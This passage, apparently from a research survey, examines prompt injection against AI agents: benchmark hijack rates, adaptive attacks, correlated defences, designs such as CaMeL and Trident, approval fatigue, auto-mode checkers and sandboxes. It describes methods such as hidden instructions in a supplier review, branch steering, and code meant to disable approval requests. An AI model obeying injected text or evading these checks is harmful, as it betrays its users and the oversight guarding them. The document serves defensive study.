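| Anthropic's coding test | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 0.41% | An adaptive attack, with 200 attempts per scenario |
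| OpenAI's indirect injection test | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%, GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | One planted instruction in one of OpenAI's test environments |

Newer models have resisted injection much better than their predecessors. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.8 failed within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time, while its successor, Opus 5, failed 2.0% of the time. OpenAI's failure rate fell by a factor of about 18 between Sol and Astra.

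In Anthropic's browser test, the safeguards around the model reduced hijacking more than improvements in the models themselves did. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 on 31.5% of attempts with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. Without safeguards, they had hijacked the earlier Sonnet 4.6 on 50.7% of attempts.

Anthropic has released newer models since July. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its September system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again. It also notes that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation it could not verify, like the one in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email.

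These figures are not a sound basis for comparing companies, because the scenarios differ and a test with 15 attempts gives the attacker more chances than a test with one. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors and reported the share of attacks that failed, whereas Anthropic reports the share that succeeded.

A shared test can still favour some models over others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test that replays 85 records of agents at work and inserts an injection into each. Gray Swan trained the attacking program against Claude models, so it may be less effective against others. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose a method that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time. This addresses part of the problem, because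 a difference between two results is hard to interpret if the model, the task and the attacker all changed at once.

### Attackers who adapt

Many tests of defences reuse a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can change an attack that fails, so a defence that blocks the whole set may still be weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in the original evaluations.

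The defences that failed included both filters and training. Three filters, including PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and a fourth let through 71%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, failed against 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. In a contest to break the defences, more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario.

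Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers favourable conditions, including a great deal of computing power and access to the filters' scores. Someone emailing a stranger's agent could not see those scores, but could get some of the same feedback by practising on their own copy of a popular agent. Some of the 12 defences were also designed to stop jailbreaks rather than injections. The study is therefore of little use for estimating how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, but it does show that blocking most of a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence that a defence is safe.

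The strength of the attacker can greatly change how well a defence performs in tests. When He and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign on the small Llama model, the stronger of their two adaptive attacks succeeded on only 12.5% of tasks, compared with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported. But He and colleagues used a small model as the attacker, and it succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks when the same Llama model had no defence.

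*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested newer commercial models as browser agents. Its fixed injections succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could revise each injection and try up to 64 times, the rates rose sharply:

| Model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Attacks that had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
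| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

The last column matters most for deletions and purchases because it covers attacks that had to change something in the application, such as a setting or a record, rather than only alter the agent's answer. Sonnet 5 resisted these attacks much better than attacks on its answers, which succeeded 40.57% of the time. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate on the first attempt but was far from the safest after 64 attempts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so the rates for today's agents may be lower.

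### When a larger collection of attacks gave a weaker agent

In November 2026, He and colleagues found that training models on a larger set of fixed attacks doesn't always help. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

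They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's on 27.5%. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second training method and with the Llama model. In three of the four comparisons, the copy trained on the larger collection was more vulnerable.

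Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the test was small. The largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40, and the researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them. In the other three comparisons, the results differed by only one or two tasks, so "three of four" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The study also compared two trained agents with each other, so it does not show that training made an agent easier to hijack than it would have been without training.

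He and colleagues suggest that the automated attackers found a few tricks that worked and reused them with different wording. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick and little else. Results with a third attacker, which earned an extra reward for finding new kinds of attack, fit this explanation. It built the largest collection, and the agents trained on that collection were the hardest to hijack in all four comparisons. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, but a developer who reports thousands of successful test attacks may have found only a handful of weaknesses.

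Their full training method also did well against attackers who adapted. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained to rank its user's instructions above text from tools, the strongest attack succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before the extra training and 10% afterwards. This is strong evidence that training can help, but an attacker with about 250 attempts still succeeded on four of the 40 tasks.

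### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others turn out, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented success rate of 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. After 500 attempts, that chance is above 99%.

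Repeated injection attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten, which is fairly close to the actual result, but more than 99% with 100.

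This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so attackers break the easy ones within a few attempts and gain little from further attempts on the hard ones. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in a test reported by VentureBeat. Without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, success by then would have been almost certain. With safeguards, the rate reached 57.1%.

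The formula therefore overestimates the risk from a very persistent attacker, while the single-attempt rate underestimates it. If attempts were independent, a 0.2% attack success rate per attempt would give Opus 5 a risk of about 3% over 15 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 2%. Extrapolating that figure to 1,000 attempts would be unreliable.

An attacker can also use one injection against many people's agents. If 50,000 agents read a poisoned page and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of hijacked agents is 100. That number is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent, but if the agents all run the same model, the outcomes will tend to cluster. Most pages might then hijack no agents, and an occasional one might hijack thousands.

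Whether premise 1 holds depends on how much damage a single successful injection can do. A 0.2% failure rate may be good enough for an agent that sorts newsletters, because the user can move a misplaced message back, but not for one that can empty a company's account, particularly if strangers can write to it as often as they like. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. For agents with powerful tools, the premise still holds despite the recent improvements, though the model's resistance does reduce the risk.

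### Barriers that fail together

Developers can combine imperfect defences. Suppose an attack has to pass four barriers that each let through 10% of attacks. If the barriers fail independently, one attack in 10,000 passes all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose all four barriers rely on the same model. One copy screens the incoming text, another works as the agent, a third reviews the agent's plan and a fourth approves the tool call. If the first copy misses an injection, the others probably will too. If they always missed the same attacks, the four barriers would let through as many as one barrier does, 1,000 in 10,000.

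Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose that 5% of attacks get past all four barriers, and that each barrier independently lets through about 5.3% of the rest. Each barrier still lets through 10% overall, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the overlap. But about 500 attacks in 10,000 would pass all four, which is 500 times as many as if the barriers were independent.

Using different models should reduce the overlap, but perhaps not by much. *BrowseSafe++* found 284 tasks on which attackers eventually hijacked all seven of the agents it tested. Attackers hijacked Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, on about 314 tasks, so roughly 90% of those tasks also defeated the other six. This suggests that different models have trouble with the same situations, though it doesn't show that one text would have fooled all seven, because the attackers wrote separate injections for each agent.

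Nasr and colleagues likewise found that their attacks got past the combinations of detectors they tested. They still consider filters worth having, because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Brodt and colleagues similarly say that requiring several agents to agree before an action goes ahead is vulnerable to correlated failures.

A barrier that does not interpret the attacker's text is less likely to share these mistakes. In Uchibeke's simulated bank, for example, an argument that persuaded the model had no effect on the code that checked each recipient against a list.

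## Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

The advice to break the chain after entry is sound only if fixed rules can constrain an agent that has read an attacker's text, and if the agent remains useful under those rules. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that follow such rules and counted the tasks they complete, so there is now evidence on both conditions.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder printer toner from the cheapest of three approved suppliers, spend no more than $150, and email a colleague once it has placed the order. In a customer review on one supplier's site, a stranger has hidden instructions to buy a gift card as well and send the toner payment to a different account. An unprotected agent reads the review in the same context window as the manager's request. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it requests two payments, and the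 harness makes both because the agent has permission to pay.

### Withholding a capability

A developer can make some attacks impossible by building the agent without something those attacks need. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for stealing data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If any one is missing, the attacker can't steal the data.

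These conditions don't cover deletion or purchases. An agent can delete a folder without sending anything out, and the toner attacker wants the office's money, not its data. Willison notes that vendors usually fix data-theft flaws by closing the channel the data would leave through, which wouldn't help in either case.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more because it widens the last condition. It advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

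- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

Deleting a file and making a payment both change state. In Meta's example, a research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, but its browser has no saved logins. A coding agent with access to live systems would instead read only material from trusted authors. An agent that needs all three properties, as the toner agent does, should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

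In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because his own conditions covered only data theft. He later added a correction, objecting that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the power to change state as "safe", when that combination can do harm even without access to anything private. The Cline case supports his objection, because the issue-sorting agent held no publishing tokens but could reach them through a shared cache.

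The rule works best when something other than the model enforces it. If the browser doesn't have the office's bank login, the agent cannot use it, whatever the model decides, and a network rule can limit the agent to the three suppliers' sites. Such isolation stops the final action, and also lateral movement if the attack has to pass through the blocked system. It does not block anything the task requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions the user has authorised. The toner agent has to be able to reach the suppliers and pay, so isolation would not prevent most of the attack.

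### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request alone. The harness then carries out that list and refuses any other call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant asked to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An injection hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the boss's address, which came from the user, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

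This design doesn't prevent the foothold, because the attacker's text still enters the context window, but it stops that text from adding new tool calls. For the toner order, the plan would be to check three suppliers, make one payment and send one email. The gift card needs a second payment, which is not in the plan. But if the agent hasn't yet found the account number or the price, the plan leaves them blank for the agent to fill in from what it reads. The review can therefore still redirect the planned payment or raise the amount.

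The protection also lasts only as long as the plan. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks that plant an instruction that takes effect when the user next says something ordinary, such as "thanks". The application then makes a new plan with the attacker's text already in the conversation.

### A separate model for untrusted text

Willison proposed a stricter design with two models in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. When the task requires reading a page, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the page and has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. Ordinary software substitutes the real value when the call runs.

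This closes the gap that conditional instructions exploit, as long as the quarantined model's free text never reaches the privileged one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis of agent designs, confirms that under a fixed plan, an injection cannot get a two-model agent to make an extra tool call. The attacker can still corrupt the quarantined model's answers, which the plan then uses.

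For the toner order, the quarantined model might follow the instructions in the review and report the attacker's account as the supplier's. The privileged model would then pay that account without ever having read its number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting such errors by giving each document to a separate, isolated model and accepting only tightly restricted answers, such as yes or no. A review on one supplier's page could then corrupt the answer about that supplier but not those about the other two.

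### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on the values the agent handles. The privileged model writes its plan as a short computer program, and an interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains that the interpreter tags every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary function that examines the tags and allows or refuses the call. A policy for the toner order could accept payments to account numbers from the office's supplier records and refuse payments to any that came from a web page. The redirected payment would then fail, even though the plan included a payment.

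This is a form of information-flow control, an older method in computer security. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as labelling each piece of data, carrying the labels along as the program runs, and detecting flows that break the rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which applies the method to an agent that plans one step at a time. Once such an agent reads one untrusted result, the whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the rules may forbid the tools it needs. FIDES therefore hides a result in a variable only when showing it would lower the conversation's trust level.

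The guarantee depends on how well the policy is written. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines the payment policy that CaMeL used on a standard test. The policy requires the recipient to come from the user but places no such condition on the amount. If a user asks the agent to pay a friend back for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, an injected price would pass. The policy also blocks some legitimate payments. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the payment fails because the user has not typed in the recipient.

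Tags on data can also miss information that leaks through which branch a plan takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of a plan that takes one of two branches depending on the quarantined model's answer. An injection can make that answer depend on a private note, so an attacker who sees which branch ran learns something about its contents, even though the agent never sent the note.

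### Permissions for one task

Least privilege usually means giving a program narrow permissions when someone installs it. An agent needs different permissions for different requests, so some designs create a new set for each task. Brodt and colleagues list least privilege as a defence against lateral movement, but it also limits the final action. In the PocketOS deletion, an overly broad token made that action possible.

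In a system called Progent, a language model writes the agent's permissions based on the user's request and updates them as tool results arrive. The updates let the system handle unexpected situations, but injected text in those results could persuade the model to widen the permissions. *Trident* (2026) prevents this by dividing the work among three models. The planner never reads untrusted text, the reader has no permissions, and the policy writer sees only trusted material: the user's request, the administrator's standing rules and the tool descriptions. Ordinary code checks everything the three models produce.

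Under this design, the toner order would go as follows:

1. Before the agent opens any page, the policy writer permits one payment of at most $150 to an account in the office's supplier records, and one email to the colleague.
2. The reader examines the suppliers' pages. It can tell the planner which of the three is cheapest, but not in its own words.
3. The code looks up that supplier's account in the office's records, and the agent pays it.
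4. If the planner proposes paying the account from the review, the code refuses. If it proposes a gift card from an approved supplier, that would be a second payment, so the code asks the manager.

The attacker can still make the agent choose the wrong supplier or buy toner that doesn't fit the printer. The office could lose up to $150, though the money would go to a real supplier. Trident does not check whether a page's claims are true, so the false stock claims in Louck and colleagues' tests could also affect which product it buys.

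It measures how much influence a page can have. An answer that can take *n* values carries log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among three suppliers carries about 1.58. The code counts these bits against a budget *β*. It counts one bit against a second budget, *σ*, whenever the planner learns whether a call succeeded and the attacker could have affected the result. With everything else fixed, an attacker can bring about at most 2^(*β*+*σ*) different sequences of visible actions, so if both budgets are zero, the attacker cannot change the sequence.

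The proof is sound, but the bound is loose in practice. In tests on tasks that depended on outside text, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and five to ten of the second. Even 24 bits in total would allow nearly 17 million sequences of calls, although each call would still have to satisfy the administrator's rules. Trident's developers set the budgets so high that the budgets never ran out, and credit the results to the hidden text, the permissions and the user's review.

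### Why defences against persistence and spread don't help here

A developer could instead protect the toner agent's memory by requiring the manager's approval before the agent saves anything, or by clearing the memory every night. They could also install a detector for messages that copy themselves from one inbox to the next. None of these measures would stop the redirected payment, because the agent makes it moments after reading the review. In Brodt and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 36 attacks used neither persistence nor lateral movement.

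These defences are still useful against attacks that need time. Trident, for example, treats anything an earlier task wrote as untrusted, so planted text cannot come back later as a trusted record. But Brodt and colleagues rate regular memory resets among the most disruptive defences for users, and a developer who can impose only one such restriction would do better to limit payments.

### How many tasks agents still complete

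Trident's developers compared their design with the others on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and on ReplanInject, their own set of 45 tasks. In 43 of the ReplanInject tasks, the agent has to read the text containing the injection to learn part of what to do. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by two models from 2025.

| Design | AgentDojo without attacks, GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo without attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReplanInject under attack, GPT-4.1 | ReplanInject under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
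|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.5 | 86.6 | 20.2 | 58.9 |
| CaMeL | 42.3 | 46.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| FIDES | 25.8 | 38.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| FIDES, asking the user | 50.5 | 84.5 | 36.6 | 75.2 |
| Progent | 76.3 | 83.5 | 35.4 | 55.7 |
| Trident | 68.0 | 79.4 | 54.2 | 64.4 |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL on either test, but it roughly halved the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo and completed fewer than one in ten on ReplanInject. Of CaMeL's 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, 116 succeeded. In 574, the policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data, and in 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the plan needed.

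These results come from a competitor, and CaMeL's score depends on how its tools are described. Its planner writes code to process a tool's output before receiving any, so it needs the output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the standard tool descriptions on two tests left out the format and that adding it was necessary for reasonable results. A developer has to add it only once for each set of tools.

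Progent completed nearly as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent, but it offered weaker protection. When its permission updates were approved automatically, 7.0% to 41.8% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model. For Trident, 3.4% to 4.8% succeeded when the testers approved every request, and none did when they assumed a user who rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. With a real user, the success rate would fall somewhere in between.

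The value of these protections depends on how often the unprotected agent fails. Unprotected Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks on AgentDojo, so the protected designs only reduced the number of tasks completed there. On ReplanInject, where the injections read like part of the job, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against unprotected Sonnet 4.5 and 68.1% of the time against unprotected GPT-4.1. Trident more than doubled the number of tasks GPT-4.1 completed under attack. Protection can make an agent more useful when attacks are common and the model is weak at resisting them. But most agents are rarely attacked, and without attacks Trident reduced GPT-4.1's completion rate on ReplanInject from about 86% to 60.7%.

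Better models might recover part of that loss. Trident's developers read the records of 48 failed runs and found that only one failed because it needed text the design had hidden. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. Some of those mistakes may still be due to the design, since a planner that cannot see a document has less information.

Protection also costs money and takes time. A ReplanInject task cost between $0.10 and $0.24 with Trident, compared with at most $0.045 for an unprotected agent. The difference is trivial for a toner order but matters more to a company that runs millions of small tasks.

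### Work that nobody can plan in advance

Xiang and colleagues object that fixed plans suit only predictable work. An agent fixing a failing program cannot know which files to change until it reads the error message, and each repair may reveal a different error. Even a routine task can fail if a service has moved to a new address since the agent wrote its plan. They add that AgentDojo results understate this problem, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions partway through. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that 34 could not handle tasks in which the agent must follow directions in what it reads.

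Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and they recommend building narrower agents. For example, a company that needs toner could use an agent that can only order toner.

Others reply that a plan can cover more surprises than critics assume. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A separate model identifies from the screen which situation applies. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo.

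Foerster and colleagues report that this kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure allows five attempts at each of 109 tasks, apparently the ones the model had completed without protection. The protected agent completed only 28% of them on the first attempt, and a user would not want an agent to make five attempts at buying something such as toner.

An attacker can also exploit the branches in an agent's plan. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because its plan includes a step for dismissing such notices. The click takes the agent to the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm, but attacks got past both defenses. The attacker still cannot add actions to the plan, so the danger depends on what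 the planned steps can do.

Xiang and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every branch of a plan for work such as debugging. They would let the agent revise its plan and have a language model judge each revision from a structured summary instead of the raw text. They acknowledge that this gives up a complete guarantee of security, and aim to make attacks harder instead.

Revising the plan still often fails when outside text decides which actions to take. On the 18 ReplanInject tasks of this kind, Trident completed between 22.0% and 41.4% under attack. When the testers granted every request, most of the successful attacks were also on these tasks, because the attacker's action looked like one more item on the list. The toner order is easier because the manager has already said what to buy, from whom and for how much.

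No design can supply limits that the user never set. If a user tells an agent to do whatever an email says, an agent that obeys an attacker's instruction in that email is doing what the user asked. The request that led Comet to clear out a Google Drive was close to this. Even against Trident, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on such tasks succeeded when every request for approval was granted.

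## Approval, spending limits and undoing the damage

Trident and other agent systems ask the user to approve some of their actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems used some form of approval while running. A request for approval is often the last chance to prevent harm. Three other controls work at about the same point: a sandbox confines the code an agent runs, a hard cap limits how much the agent can spend or delete, and a delay or undo function lets the owner cancel or reverse an action.

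Brodt and colleagues include confirmation and sandboxes among their 21 classes of defence. They write that confirmation reduces the risk but can't prevent an attack, because people make mistakes. None of the 21 is a spending cap, a delay or an undo function, although their class of fixed policy rules could include a cap. The gap is surprising because they advise defenders to assume the injection will get in.

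### Confirmation in Amazon Q and Kiro

In mid-2025, researchers found that injected text could get Amazon's coding tools to take harmful actions without asking the user. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin published on 7 October, lists the resulting changes:

- From 17 July, Amazon Q asked before running certain commands that search for files or display text.
- From 29 July, it also asked before certain network commands that could leak data.
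- From 1 August, Kiro, a separate coding tool, asked before actions that could run code through its settings files, but only in its Supervised mode.

The commands in the first two changes look harmless, which is presumably why Amazon Q had run them without asking. A list of commands that need approval will always miss some, because many different commands can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. In 52 of them, a filter failed because it checked a command's wording and not its effect.

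These changes would not have stopped the wiper instruction an intruder planted in Amazon Q that July, because the intruder's code was meant to turn off approval requests.

### How often people approve harmful requests

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. To measure what people miss, researchers have to show them harmful requests.

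Once in each session, Anthropic changed the text of an approval request to show its 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, using one of four prompt designs. In a browser game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Its developer published the results in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

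| Who judged the requests | How common harmful requests were | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers doing coding tasks | One per session | 86.4% |
| Volunteers shown an ordinary approval prompt | Half of all requests | 55.0% |
| Players of the browser game | About a third of all requests | About a third |

People did worst where harmful requests were rarest, and they are even rarer in ordinary use. But the tests also differ in other ways. Two-thirds of Hossain and colleagues' harmful requests looked normal on their own and were harmful only because of what the agent had done earlier. The testers in Anthropic's study were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing approval requests with an automatic check.

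The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. Because they missed about 83% even at the start, sending fewer requests would have solved only a small part of the problem.

People also block safe commands by mistake. Only 20.8% of the game's players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. At work, a user who keeps blocking safe commands will probably tire of the interruptions and turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

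A compromised agent is even harder to notice when it makes no suspicious request. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to do with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed a problem when the screen showed a fixed warning about the risks. This rose to 20% with a reminder that stayed in view, and to 25% with alerts that interrupted the work. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

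The alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web-search task, the share of people who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% with the fixed notice to 50% with alerts, but in an email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The groups were small, so these figures are rough. Some people who missed the attack said the warnings had made them trust the agent more.

### Asking only about irreversible actions

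Supporters of confirmation can reply that agents ask about too many things. Cosmic, a software company, reports that Anthropic found only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 tool calls would include about four irreversible ones, and a user could reasonably be expected to read four requests.

The *Operator system card* lists confirmation before critical actions as a safeguard for Operator, OpenAI's 2025 browser agent. Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes the standing instructions, which told the model to ask before the final step of a purchase, deletion or message, but not before adding an item to a cart. A hijacked model might ignore such an instruction, so it is safer for the harness to ask for confirmation.

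*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts every action before it runs. The gate blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they noticed a danger, but the difference still suggests that they were reading the plans.

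The main difficulty is deciding which actions are irreversible. A command to build a program may run any code in the project, so the same request can be harmless in one project and disastrous in another. The 0.8% figure counts actions that appeared irreversible, but a successful attack may use an action that doesn't appear irreversible.

Many experienced users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. According to Cosmic, new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching the agent may work well for a long task that is slowly going wrong, but an injected agent can delete a folder before anyone can react.

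### What an approval request should show

In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text makes the agent copy the full invoice data into the report, and the agent then asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the report has an ordinary filename, so the user would have to know how the agent made the report to notice anything wrong.

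Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of harmful requests. They approved 43.3% when the prompt also showed the exact details of the tool call, and 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's actions. They approved 24.2% with a fourth prompt, which contained the same information as the third but stated what the combined steps would do, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, but better information had a large effect overall.

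The fourth design also slowed decisions, from a median of 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33. Users might accept this for four requests a day, but are unlikely to for 100. Even the best design let through nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

An approval request is much less useful if the agent describes the action in its own words, because an attacker who controls the agent can also control the description. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description, and 98% when separate software wrote the request from the actual tool call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how well people would do, though they couldn't object to something the description leaves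 out either.

European payment rules require the approval code for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, and the customer must see both. If either changes, the code stops working. An agent's approval requests could follow the same rule, so that a hijacked agent can't get approval for one action and carry out another.

Even accurate requests can be a problem if there are too many of them. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that met these conditions and limited how many requests an agent could make. An agent that kept sending requests still got a simulated person to approve a harmful one 45% to 60% of the time.

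### Replacing the person with an automatic check

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by no longer asking users to approve most actions. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In this mode, a language model reviews actions that could do harm and blocks those it considers dangerous. The model blocked 89% of the commands from the test with 1,053 people, while the participants blocked 13.6%.

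Combining the two would have helped very little. The automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those.

A model that checks another model may share its weaknesses, but Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the outside text it has read. Injected instructions therefore can't directly reach the checker, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

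In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic has since improved the check but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

There is less evidence on how much the check helps against prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against the newest Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so there were very few successful attacks for the check to prevent.

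Auto mode also prevents a hijacked agent from trying one variation after another until something gets through. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

### Containing code in a sandbox

In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files a program can change and which internet addresses it can contact, so nobody has to judge whether a command is dangerous. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that both restrictions are necessary. Without the network restriction, a program could send out any private file it can read, and without the file restriction, it could alter the system and escape the network restriction. Both restrictions also apply to any programs that a sandboxed program starts.

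Sandboxing can also reduce approval fatigue, because the agent doesn't need permission for each action inside the sandbox. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission requests after the company introduced a sandbox for Claude Code.

But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any internet access can still leak data it can read, and that one with permission to edit a project can still damage it. It is safest to keep passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox. In the online version of Claude Code, a separate program holds the user's GitHub token. It checks each request from the sandbox before adding the token and passing the request on.

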